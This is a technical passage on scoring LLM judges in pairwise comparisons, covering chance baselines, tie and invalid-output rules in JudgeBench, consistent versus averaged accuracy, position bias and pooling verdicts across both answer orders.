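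Rescaling from the fixed 25% baseline shows how far a judge is ahead of one that tosses a coin for each verdict, and it leaves the ranking of judges unchanged because the baseline is the same for all of them. Half of a judge's consistency is a better baseline for testing whether its verdicts carry any information about correctness, but using it can change the ranking. Suppose two judges both score 45%, one with a consistency of 60% and the other with 90%. Rescaled from 25%, both get 26.7%. Rescaled from half their consistency, the first gets 21.4% and the second gets 0%, because the second is wrong in both orders as often as it is right in both. Anyone publishing a rescaled score should state the baseline and the judge's consistency next to it.

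Christensen shows that rescaling multiplies a score's standard error by 1/(1 − p_g), so a 25% baseline makes the error a third larger. If the baseline is instead half the consistency rate, it also has sampling error of its own, because it is calculated from the same verdicts as the score.

In sensory testing, Christensen raises any result below the guessing rate to the guessing rate, because the true probability of a correct answer cannot be lower in those tests. A language model judge's true probability can fall below the guessing rate, so this convention does not apply to judges. Applying it to o1's conciseness score would produce a zero and hide the model's strong preference for the wrong answer.

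Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form as the rescaled score. Its baseline is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For kappa, as for any rescaled score, the score and the baseline must cover the same set of pairs, but in published figures they sometimes cover different ones.

*Reliability without Validity* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of 0.511. The paper attributes such gaps to a chance baseline of about one third, for the three labels A, B and tie. But that baseline would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 would require a baseline of 69%. The likely reason is that the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, while the kappa appears to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from comparing different sets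 of pairs rather than from correcting for chance.

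## Ties, unusable answers and the 50% line in JudgeBench

Many judges can answer "tie" as well as A or B, and some outputs contain no readable verdict. The scorer then has to decide whether the pair can still pass. The rule for this varies between papers, and it affects the score a guesser would get. JudgeBench accepts some ties, and it compares its results with a 50% chance baseline that is correct for only some of its judges.

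### Fail it, halve it or let it pass

The strictest rule treats every tie as a failure. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a tie in either run makes a pair order-sensitive, even if the other run names a winner. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares methods for reducing judges' biases, counts a tie as wrong unless the label is also a tie. It argues that systems built on these verdicts need a definite answer, so half credit for ties would overstate agreement in practice.

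Half credit for ties raises scores, but it also gives every judge the same baseline. If a tie earns half a point and the scorer averages the two runs, a judge with no knowledge scores 50% on average, however often it ties. If ties count as wrong, the baseline for a single verdict is (1 − t)/2, where t is the tie rate. *Judging the Judges* reports tie rates of 3% to 31%, which would put the baseline between 48.5% and 34.5%.

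However, averaging the two runs gives averaged accuracy, which doesn't require the judge to be right in both orders. Multiplying the run scores comes closer to requiring this. A correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other then score half a point together, two ties score a quarter, and a flip scores zero. A guesser with no position bias and independent runs averages half a point per run, so its expected score is 25% at any tie rate.

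JudgeBench instead gives full credit for one correct verdict and one tie. Suppose a guesser ties with probability t in each run and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. It is right in both runs with probability (1 − t)²/4, and right in one and tied in the other with probability t(1 − t). Its expected score is the sum:

(1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4.

The chance baseline is 25% without ties. It peaks at 33.3% when a third of verdicts are ties, returns to 25% at two thirds, and then falls towards zero.

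| Tie rate | Independent guesser, two correct verdicts required | Independent guesser, JudgeBench rule | Guesser unaffected by order, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 20.3% | 29.3% | 45.0% |
| 33.3% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |

The last column is the same under both rules because a judge unaffected by order ties in both runs or in neither.

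The JudgeBench rule also weakens the check on position bias. A judge that ties half the time and otherwise picks the first answer can never be right in both orders, so it scores 0% under the strict rule. Under the JudgeBench rule it scores 25%, because it gets credit when it picks the right answer in one order and ties in the other.

Some studies leave out ties. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes when ties counted, and on 85% of the 859 votes without a tie. They put the agreement between two random judges at 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. The 85% is higher partly because the excluded votes include GPT-4 verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which the team treated as ties.

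The 33% figure assumes that judges use win, loss and tie equally often. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) had four models compare answers in both orders. The paper warns against measuring their consistency against 50%, because chance agreement depends on how often a judge calls wins, losses and ties. An unbiased guesser that ties with probability t gives the same verdict in both orders with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2. This is 50% with no ties, 33.3% when a third of verdicts are ties, and 66% when 80% are. One judge, deepseek-v4-pro, was consistent on 32% of pairs in a comparison of engineering advice, which is far below 50% but close to the rate expected from a guesser that ties a third of the time. Ai and colleagues likewise note that large differences in tie use change both raw and chance-corrected agreement between judges.

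### When there is no verdict to read

An unusable answer can come from the judge or from the service running it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3.6 27B returned a valid output for 4,998 of 5,172 judgments. The study counted the other 174 as errors, although many came from failures, such as rate limits, that were unrelated to the answers being compared. It reasonably allowed up to three attempts when a connection failed, but did not rerun the judge to get a better answer.

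Replies that the judge completed are harder to classify. One JudgeBench judge, Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b, returned "10/10", "3" and "Neither A nor B". The last could be read as a tie, but the other two don't identify a winner. If a share u of runs give unusable answers and every such answer fails the pair, the coin-tossing baseline falls to (1 − u)²/4, or about 20% when u is 10%. If unusable answers count as ties, the tie formulas apply instead.

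*JudgeBench* does not specify how to score a pair of verdicts when one is correct and the other is invalid. This choice matters for Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b because the published table lists 246 of its 700 verdicts as invalid. (The accompanying text gives 215, which is the table's count of B verdicts.) A guesser with the same share of invalid verdicts would score 10.5% if such pairs fail and 33.3% if they pass. The judge scored 39.4%, which is above both.

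### How JudgeBench scores a pair

JudgeBench has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and JudgeBench kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers, pairing one of each. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style and length, averaging about 562 tokens when correct and 561 when incorrect.

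JudgeBench shows each judge every pair in both orders, usually at temperature 0. A pair passes if both verdicts are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie. Reversed verdicts and double ties fail because, JudgeBench argues, the judge is guessing or cannot reliably tell the answers apart. Singh and colleagues cite JudgeBench as a precedent for running both orders, but their formula requires two correct verdicts. The two scores are identical for a judge that never ties.

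Whether the judge can declare a tie depends on the prompt. The Vanilla prompt asks only for the better answer and forbids ties. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own solution first, then choose among five verdicts, one of which is a tie. GPT-4o scored 50.86% with Vanilla and 56.57% with Arena-Hard. The extra reasoning may well have helped, but the tie option could account for some of the 5.7-point gain, since it can add up to 8.3 points to the score of a judge that guesses.

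### The scores below 50%

JudgeBench includes two figures that plot scores computed with the two-order rule against a 50% line labelled as random guessing. It describes GPT-4o with the plain prompt as no better than random guessing, and all the fine-tuned judges except Skywork's as significantly below the random baseline. A 50% baseline is right for a single verdict, but it should be 25% for two independent verdicts without ties.

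GPT-4o passed 178 of the 350 pairs with the plain prompt. To do that without knowing the correct answers, it would have had to make the same choice in both orders on virtually every pair, with 178 right and 172 wrong. Each pair on which it flipped is one fewer that it could have got wrong in both orders. If it flipped on 20% of pairs, for example, it was right in both orders on 178 and wrong in both on only 102. A consistent accuracy above 50% is always more than half of the judge's consistency, but a lead this small could still be luck if the judge hardly ever flips.

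For the fine-tuned judges, the paper reports how many of the 700 verdicts were ties or invalid. The last column below shows what an unbiased guesser with the same rates of ties and invalid verdicts would score under the JudgeBench rule. Where a judge gave invalid verdicts, the lower figure is the score if an invalid verdict fails the pair, and the higher figure is the score if it counts as a tie.

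| Judge | Score | Ties | Invalid | Guesser with the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 68.4% | 8.9% | 16.8–18.8% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 10.3% | 0% | 29.3% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Prometheus2-7b | 34.9% | 0% | 10.4% | 20.1–29.4% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 30.3% |
| AutoJ | 36.6% | 4.7% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b | 39.4% | 0% | 35.1% | 10.5–33.3% |
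| Prometheus2-8x7b | 40.3% | 0% | 5.9% | 22.2–27.7% |
| Skywork-8B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Skywork-70B | 57.4% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Five of the eight judges below the 50% line score higher than the matching guesser, and JudgeLM-13B is almost level with it.

JudgeLM-7B scored 25.14%, about what coin-tossing without ties would give. A guesser that tied as often as JudgeLM-7B would score 29.3%. JudgeLM-7B also chose response A more often than B, 399 times to 229. A guesser with the same tie rate and the same preference for A would score 27.9%, or about 98 pairs, while JudgeLM-7B passed 88.

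Even this comparison assumes that the two runs are independent. Without that assumption, the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the rule produces a winner, right or wrong. JudgeLM-7B was inconsistent on 59.7% of pairs. Depending on how its 72 ties were distributed, the rule produced a winner on 105 to 213 pairs, so the baseline is between 15% and 30%. We can't tell from the published totals whether JudgeLM-7B was better or worse than chance. The same calculation gives AutoJ a baseline of at most 33%, below its score of 36.6%.

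Verdicts for individual pairs would settle the matter. Stanford's dataset page for *JudgeBench* has item-level results for 19 judges, but its 2,897 responses are too few to include every judge's verdict on every pair.

Much of PandaLM's low score of 13.14% comes from how rarely it chose an answer and from truncated answers. It picked A or B in only 159 of its 700 verdicts, so it could not have reached 50% even if every choice had been correct. Its maximum was 45.4%, which would have required all 159 to be correct, each on a different pair with a tie in the other order. Its actual score is also below the 17% to 19% expected from a guesser with the same rates. But if PandaLM tended to tie on the same pairs in both orders, fewer pairs could pass and its true baseline would be lower. Because of its 2,048-token limit, the team also had to cut the beginnings off long answers to fit both into the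 prompt.

The base model Mistral-7B got similar scores with two prompts for quite different reasons. With the plain prompt, it picked response A in 624 of 700 runs and scored 7.43%. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it returned a tie in 618 of 700 runs and scored 6.57%. Random guessing with the same answer frequencies would score about 9.7% and 10.7%, respectively. The paper compares both results with 38.31% for Prometheus2-7b, a fine-tuned version of the same model, but that figure covers only the knowledge pairs. Prometheus2-7b scored 34.86% on all 350 pairs, which is still far higher.

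Several general-purpose models with the Arena-Hard prompt also score below 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47.1%, Llama-3.1-8B 40.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 39.7%, all above 33.3%, the most an independent guesser can expect. A guesser would match Claude 3 Haiku's 33.1% only if it called a tie in about a third of its verdicts. On a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model scored 44.8% as a judge, down from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs. The drop suggests that it has trouble spotting its own mistakes, but its score is not below chance.

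### Where 50% is the right baseline

The 50% line is the correct chance baseline for a judge whose guesses do not depend on order, such as a pointwise judge. The five reward models in *JudgeBench* are pointwise and score 59.4% to 64.3%, which is 9 to 14 points above this baseline. *JudgeBench* reports these models in a separate table, and its figures with the 50% line show only pairwise judges.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also gives 50% as the random baseline when there are two answers per question. Its own baseline is 25% because the model must pick the best of four answers, not because it runs two orders.

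A 25% chance baseline would make a pointwise judge look good even if it did no better than guessing. *CLM-as-a-Judge* tested CLM, an open model that compares embeddings (numerical representations of text), on JudgeBench. CLM's choices almost never change with the order. It scored 47.5%, with a 95% interval of 42.6% to 51.8%. Because that interval includes 50%, its choices were indistinguishable from guessing, yet against a 25% baseline the same score would look like almost twice chance.

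The pointwise baseline also falls if two answers can receive the same score and ties count as wrong. Ties are rare with most reward models, which output finely graded numbers, but language models asked for a score tend to reuse a few round numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs tied. If those ties counted as wrong, a guesser with the same tie rate would score about 16.5%. Giving ties half credit would restore the baseline to 50%. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it almost always picked one, even though the prompt allowed ties.

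Pairwise and pointwise judges in the same table therefore need different baselines. On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both scored 64.29%. The reward model's choices don't depend on order, so it was wrong on the other 35.7%. Some of Claude's failures may have been flips or double ties, in which case it chose the wrong answer less often. Claude's lead over its own baseline is at least as large as the reward model's, and probably larger.

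The same correction can shrink an apparently large gap between judges. JudgeBench reports 62.29% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 40.86% for Llama-3.1-8B, the general-purpose model it is built on. If Llama's judgments yielded a winner under the rule on 60% of pairs, its baseline would be 30% and it would score about 11 points above that, compared with about 12 points above a 50% baseline for the reward model. The reward model would still pass far more pairs, but mainly because its verdict doesn't change when the order is swapped.

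Single-order results avoid the mismatch because the baseline is 50% for both kinds of judge when every output is a usable A or B. On the same 350 pairs, *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports single-order accuracies of 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 71.1% for Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter reward model.

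## How consistent accuracy compares with averaged accuracy

A judge can score more than 20 points lower on consistent accuracy than on averaged accuracy for the same pairs. If every output is a usable A or B, the difference depends only on how often the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, so a reader who knows this flip rate can convert one score into the other.

### Half the flip rate

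Averaged accuracy is R + (P1 + P2)/2, and consistent accuracy is R. Since P1 + P2 is the flip rate,

consistent accuracy = averaged accuracy − flip rate / 2.

For the example judge with 30 flips in 100 pairs, this gives 67 − 15 = 52%.

The flip rate is also one minus consistency, so the same formula can be written as

consistent accuracy = (averaged accuracy − 50%) + consistency / 2.

The first term is the judge's lead over its own chance baseline, and the second is that baseline. For the example judge, the terms are 17 and 35 points. Two extra points of consistency add as much as one extra point of averaged accuracy, so a judge can raise its consistent accuracy without getting any better at recognizing correct answers.

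Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency on their set of near-identical answers from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt. They warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy, and continued to use the prompt without examples. On labelled pairs, a 12.5-point gain in consistency would add 6.25 points to consistent accuracy even if averaged accuracy stayed the same.

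Averaged accuracy also limits consistent accuracy. If averaged accuracy is A, consistent accuracy is at most A, and the two are equal when the judge never flips. Consistent accuracy is lowest when every wrong verdict belongs to a flipped pair. The judge then flips on 2(1 − A) of the pairs and is right in both orders on the rest, so consistent accuracy is 2A − 1. If A is below 50%, the lower limit is zero.

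An averaged accuracy of 60% is compatible with any consistent accuracy from 20% to 60%, but at 95% the range is only 90% to 95%. The choice of measure therefore matters most for weak judges and difficult pairs. If a paper reports first-position and second-position accuracy separately, the lower of the two is the upper limit on consistent accuracy, because a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders.

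### When the two measures disagree about the better judge

A judge that leads another by d points of averaged accuracy will trail it on consistent accuracy if its flip rate is more than 2d points higher. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training judges, reports examples of this. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with EvalPlanner-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. PPE Correctness contains about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, in areas such as mathematics, science and code.

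| Judge and test set | Averaged accuracy | Flip rate | Consistent accuracy, reported | Consistent accuracy, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PPE Correctness | 54.4% | 44.1% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| EvalPlanner-8B, PPE Correctness | 52.7% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 54.9% | 37.4% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| EvalPlanner-8B, JudgeBench | 50.5% | 30.5% | 30.3% | 35.3% |

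On PPE Correctness, Llama's averaged accuracy is 1.7 points higher than EvalPlanner's, but its consistent accuracy is 7.1 points lower. EvalPlanner's lead on consistent accuracy comes entirely from its flip rate, which is 18.4 points lower than Llama's and adds 9.2 points to its relative score. On JudgeBench, the flip rates are closer, and Llama leads on both measures.

The ranking can also change among newer judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each answer instead of text, alongside many language models. The study reports how many JudgeBench pairs each judge got right in both orders and how many it flipped on, which is enough to calculate averaged accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scores 80.6% on averaged accuracy, JEV 79.6% and the open model Qwen3.5 27B 78.6%. These three judges are practically level, since one percentage point is only three or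 four of the 350 pairs. On consistent accuracy, JEV leads with 74.0%, followed by Qwen3.5 with 69.7% and Gemini 3 Flash with 68.3%. Gemini 3 Flash trails JEV by 5.7 points here because it flipped on 86 pairs, while JEV flipped on 39.

Jeon and colleagues found the opposite on their benchmark of speech recordings. Five audio judges ranked in the same order by overall accuracy, consistency and consistent accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, with an overall accuracy of 61.5%, and SpeechJudge-7B came last, with 33.8%.

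This agreement is unsurprising given the formula, since a judge that is ahead on both averaged accuracy and consistency must also be ahead on consistent accuracy. The formula is only approximate for that benchmark because it includes ties. The accuracies were also fairly spread out. The closest two, GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, were 2.4 points apart, so their order would have reversed only if the more accurate judge had a flip rate at least about five points higher. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of measure rarely matters, especially for judges that are close in accuracy but differ in consistency.

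### Checking a published table

The last two columns of the *J1* table should match, but the reported scores are 2 to 5 points lower than the formula predicts. Rounding to one decimal place can explain only about 0.1 points.

Outputs with no usable verdict probably cause the discrepancy. Averaged accuracy exceeds consistent accuracy by half the share of pairs with exactly one correct verdict. If every output is A or B, these are the flipped pairs. But if one run is correct and the other is a tie or can't be read, the pair adds half a point to averaged accuracy without counting as a flip. Doubling the discrepancy gives an estimate of the share of such pairs. For Llama on JudgeBench, the percentages convert to whole numbers, with 384 correct verdicts, 113 pairs right in both orders and 131 flips. That leaves 384 − 2 × 113 − 131 = 27 pairs that had exactly one correct verdict but were not flips.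 The same calculation gives about 35 pairs for EvalPlanner.

The direction of a discrepancy can show how a paper counted its flips. A reported score below the prediction, as here, suggests that the flip rate leaves out pairs with an unusable verdict. A score above the prediction suggests that the flip rate includes them, since a pair with one wrong and one unusable verdict then raises the flip rate without adding to averaged accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* publishes both kinds of flip rate. For Qwen3.6 27B on JudgeBench, the rate is 8.0% among pairs with two usable verdicts and 30.9% when pairs with an unusable verdict count as flips.

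A discrepancy can also mean that the figures come from different runs or different sets of pairs, so it is a reason to look for the paper's counting rules but doesn't prove which rule was used. The reversal on PPE Correctness holds despite the discrepancy. About 4.3% of Llama's pairs there had one correct verdict and one unusable one. Even if all of these pairs had counted as correct, Llama's consistent accuracy would be 34.5%, still below EvalPlanner's 37.3%.

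### What a flipped pair is worth

Averaged accuracy gives half a point to a pair whose verdict changes with presentation order, and consistent accuracy gives it none. Which metric is appropriate depends on how the verdict will be used.

Half credit for flipped pairs is right if the judge will run only once on each pair, in random order. Xu and colleagues similarly say of ContextualJudgeBench that single-run accuracy may be more realistic when there is only time or money for one run. An actual run will differ somewhat from the average because the order of each flipped pair is random. JEV flipped on 39 JudgeBench pairs and was right on 16 of them in the study's first run, which gave it 78.6% instead of its average of 79.6%.

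Half credit is also useful in tournaments, where a judge picks the best of several answers by comparing them in pairs. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tests judges this way, with every pair compared in both orders. An answer gets one point if the judge prefers it both times, and each answer gets half a point if the judge's preference changes with the order. The answer with the most points wins. In any one comparison, the better answer's expected points equal the judge's averaged accuracy.

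A flip may do little harm to a ranking for another reason, according to Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Each text i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats text j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data, a measure of how well the model fits, by exactly the difference in strength between the two texts. If the difference is 0.1, the stronger text should win about 52% of the time, so a reversal barely matters. If the difference is 3, it should win about 95% of the time, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error. Judges flip mostly on close pairs, where a mistake affects the ranking least.

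Brocai and Becker tested this with six small judges on two collections of 200 human-rated texts, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading-passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the human one, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all twelve combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs far apart in quality and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The lower correlation is not negligible, and twelve data points are too few to rule out a real relationship. The Gemma result is better evidence that a judge can change most of its verdicts when the order is swapped and still rank texts fairly well. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that this result is less informative about rankings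 of closely matched models, where most pairs are close in quality.

Consistent accuracy is the better measure when someone runs both orders and acts only on verdicts that agree, because it predicts how often this check will settle on the correct answer. For the remaining pairs, the check either settles on the wrong answer or leaves the pair unsettled, perhaps for a person to judge. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that judge image edits, points out that requiring agreement filters out unstable verdicts rather than resolving them. In that audit, the judge qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed, so the check could settle at most 39.1% of those pairs.

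Consistent accuracy combines how often the check reaches a verdict with how often that verdict is right:

consistent accuracy = consistency × share of consistent verdicts that are correct.

The example judge picks the same response in both orders on 70% of pairs and is right on 74% of those, so its consistent accuracy is 52%. Another judge could also reach 52% by being consistent on every pair and right on barely half. The first judge would suit someone who can send inconsistent pairs elsewhere, because it picks the wrong response in both orders far less often.

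On PPE Correctness, EvalPlanner gave a correct verdict in both orders on 37.3% of pairs, compared with 30.2% for Llama. But EvalPlanner may have been wrong in both orders on as many as 31.9% of pairs, compared with at most 21.4% for Llama. If being wrong in both orders is worse than leaving a pair unsettled, Llama could be the better choice despite its lower consistent accuracy.

The treatment of flips also affects comparisons between pairwise and pointwise judges. When Whitehouse and colleagues ran the same Llama model as a pointwise judge instead of a pairwise one, its consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 30.2% to 42.9%. The pointwise version gave both answers the same score on 25.1% of pairs. With half credit for those ties, it scores about 55.5%, only about a point above the pairwise version's averaged accuracy of 54.4%. Scoring the answers separately therefore produced many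 more consistently correct verdicts, but there is little sign that it made the model better at telling which answer was correct. On JudgeBench, the pointwise version still leads by about five points with half credit for ties.

### Whether averaged accuracy hides position bias

*What Proves You Wrong* argues against simply averaging the two orders, because the average hides which comparisons the judge cannot resolve. Averaged accuracy on its own does hide this. A judge that always picks the first answer, one that tosses a coin and one that always prefers the answer with more commas all average 50%.

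Reporting first-position and second-position accuracy alongside the average recovers part of this information. The gap between the two positions is P1 − P2, the judge's net lean towards the first position. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 99 JudgeBench pairs, picking the first-shown answer both times on 83 and the second-shown answer both times on 16. Its first-position accuracy was 76.0% and its second-position accuracy was 56.9%, a gap that shows the bias hidden by its average of 66.4%.

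Flips toward the first answer and flips toward the second cancel out in the gap. GPT-OSS 120B flipped almost as often, on 84 of the 337 JudgeBench pairs where both outputs were valid. But it picked the answer shown first in both orders on 36 of them and the answer shown second in both orders on 48, so the gap was under 4 points. The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the gap and can be much larger.

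The accuracy gap between the two runs also doesn't measure position bias if each run mixes pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second, as in the *J1* results for PPE Correctness. Llama scored 54.7% in one run and 54.1% in the other, but it changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the order was swapped, so the 0.6-point gap is not evidence that it was unbiased.

Consistent accuracy can't identify position bias on its own either. A judge that is right in both orders on half the pairs and wrong in both on the other half scores 50%. So does a judge that is right in both orders on half the pairs and picks the first-shown answer on the rest. Their averaged accuracies are 50% and 75%, respectively. Readers can tell such judges apart if both single-position accuracies are reported alongside consistent accuracy. Further analysis is needed to work out how much of the flipping is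 due to position and how sensitive the judge is apart from position bias.

### Pooling both orders into one verdict

Both measures treat a narrow preference and a strong one alike. If the judge gives probabilities, a third option is to average them over the two orders and choose the answer with the higher average. For answers X and Y,

pooled probability of X = ½ × (probability of X when X comes first + probability of X when X comes second).

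Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 90% when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. Its separate verdicts conflict, but the two probabilities average 65%, so X wins. If position adds 25 points to whichever answer comes first, averaging removes the effect exactly. Swapping the answers cannot change the averaged verdict, and a judge with no knowledge scores 50% under this method.

Pooling doesn't change the verdict on pairs where the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, at least when there are only two options and each verdict goes to the more probable one. The pooled score therefore lies between consistent accuracy, if pooling gets every flipped pair wrong, and optimistic accuracy, if it gets every flipped pair right. It exceeds averaged accuracy only if pooling gets more than half of the flipped pairs right.

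*JEV-as-a-Judge* tested pooling with 18 judges on 1,850 pairs, 1,500 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. JEV returns probabilities directly, while the general-purpose language models wrote theirs out as text. The study compares the pooled score with the score from a single run in random order. The table also includes the consistent and averaged accuracies implied by the study's counts.

| Judge | Single run | Consistent accuracy | Averaged accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
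|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 89.9% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 86.1% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.3% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% |

Pooling raised JEV's score by 0.76 points over the single run (95% interval 0.00 to 1.57), but about 0.3 points of that gain arose because the single run happened to score below JEV's average. Pooling resolved roughly 56 of JEV's 95 flips correctly, slightly better than chance. For Gemini 3 Flash, it resolved slightly fewer than half correctly.

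The study's largest gain also shrinks on this comparison. On 270 held-out JudgeBench pairs, pooling raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 6.1 points, the only gain that remained significant after a correction for testing 18 judges. On the full set of 350 pairs, this judge scored 76.0% in the first order and, by the study's counts, 85.1% in the reverse order. Its averaged accuracy was 80.6%, which is 4.6 points above its first-order score. Much of the apparent benefit of pooling therefore probably arose because the judge happened to score low in the first order.

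Pooling can also lose pairs. Qwen3.6 27B dropped 3.2 points because the study required valid outputs in both orders, and 67 pairs that were right in the first run failed in the second. These results fit the paper's description of pooling as "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

*Joint Consistency* (2026), a method for choosing among several attempts at a mathematics problem, gained similarly little from using both orders, which raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.1%.

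Pooling helped a weaker judge much more in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). They read the probabilities from the model's output instead of asking the model to write them. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before choosing between two answers from RewardBench. Combining its verdicts from the two orders, with half credit for a conflict, gave 68.9%, while pooling the probabilities first gave 74.2%. When the prompt also allowed ties, the scores were 56.7% and 73.1%. For GPT-4o without a tie option, pooling added only 0.2 points with written reasoning and 0.8 without it.

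Both pooled and combined scores in that study use both orders, so the gain for Llama can't be due to the choice of order. Llama's probabilities contained information about the correct answer even on pairs where its verdicts conflicted. Pooling seems most worthwhile for judges like Llama that flip often but have a stronger preference when they are right. Pooling needs the same two runs as consistent accuracy, so anyone who has the probabilities can calculate both.

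Pooling can make a judge's confidence more useful even when it barely changes accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured how often a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict, where 50% would mean confidence was uninformative. Pooling raised this from 82% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 69% to 83% for Qwen3.5 27B, but it stayed at about 86% for JEV. More informative confidence helps people decide which verdicts to check, which is also a common reason for running both orders.

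### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often will one run in random order be right? | Averaged accuracy |
| How often will two runs agree on the correct answer? | Consistent accuracy |
| How many pairs will two runs leave unsettled? | Flip rate, plus ties and unusable outputs |
| When two runs agree, how often are they right? | Consistent accuracy divided by consistency |
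| Do the verdicts carry information about correctness? | Averaged accuracy compared with 50%, if every output is A or B |
| Does the judge lean towards one position overall? | First-position accuracy minus second-position accuracy |
| How often is a verdict from pooled probabilities right? | Pooled accuracy |

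## Telling skill apart from position bias and random variation

A judge can change its choice after a swap because it prefers one position, or because its verdicts vary between runs even when the order stays the same. Consistent accuracy penalizes both, but they need different remedies. A majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a position preference, and it can lower a biased judge's score further.

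### What random variation costs

Take a judge with no position bias that is right on pair i with probability pᵢ, independently on each run. It is right in both orders with probability pᵢ², so its expected consistent accuracy is the mean of pᵢ² over all pairs. That can be written as

mean of pᵢ² = (mean of pᵢ)² + variance of pᵢ.

The mean of pᵢ is the judge's averaged accuracy, and the variance of pᵢ reflects how much the pairs differ in difficulty for this judge. The table shows three judges with an averaged accuracy of 70%.

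| Chance of a correct verdict | Expected consistent accuracy | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 49% | 42% |
| 95% on half the pairs, 45% on the rest | 55.3% | 29.5% |
| 100% on 70% of pairs, 0% on the rest | 70% | 0% |

None of these judges has position bias, yet their scores differ by up to 21 points. A consistent accuracy far below averaged accuracy is therefore not enough to show position bias.

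### Repeating the same order

Position bias can be separated from random variation by running the judge at least twice in each order and comparing how often its choice changes between identical runs with how often it changes after a swap. If random variation is the only cause of the changes, the two rates should be about equal. A judge that always picks the first answer never changes its choice between identical runs and always changes it after a swap.

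The comparison has an exact form. Suppose the judge picks answer X with probability u when X comes first and v when X comes second, and its runs are independent. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2u(1 − u) or 2v(1 − v), depending on the order. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability u(1 − v) + v(1 − u). Subtracting the average same-order rate from the flip rate gives

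flip rate − same-order change rate = mean of (u − v)² over all pairs.

This control needs no correct labels, but small order effects are hard to see because the difference in pick rates is squared. If a judge picks X 60% of the time when X comes first and 50% when it comes second, swapping the order raises the rate of changed verdicts by only one percentage point. Similar rates with and without swapping therefore rule out a strong order effect but not a mild one.

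Stable verdicts across repeated runs are not, on their own, evidence against position bias. *Reliability without Validity* reran its judges at temperature 0, with caching disabled so that each repeat was a fresh run. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and also the strongest lean towards one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had the second-strongest lean. A strong position preference should make repeats more stable because chance then decides fewer verdicts, though the paper calls the result a paradox. An earlier framework for studying position bias already measured "repetition stability" separately from position consistency, according to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024).

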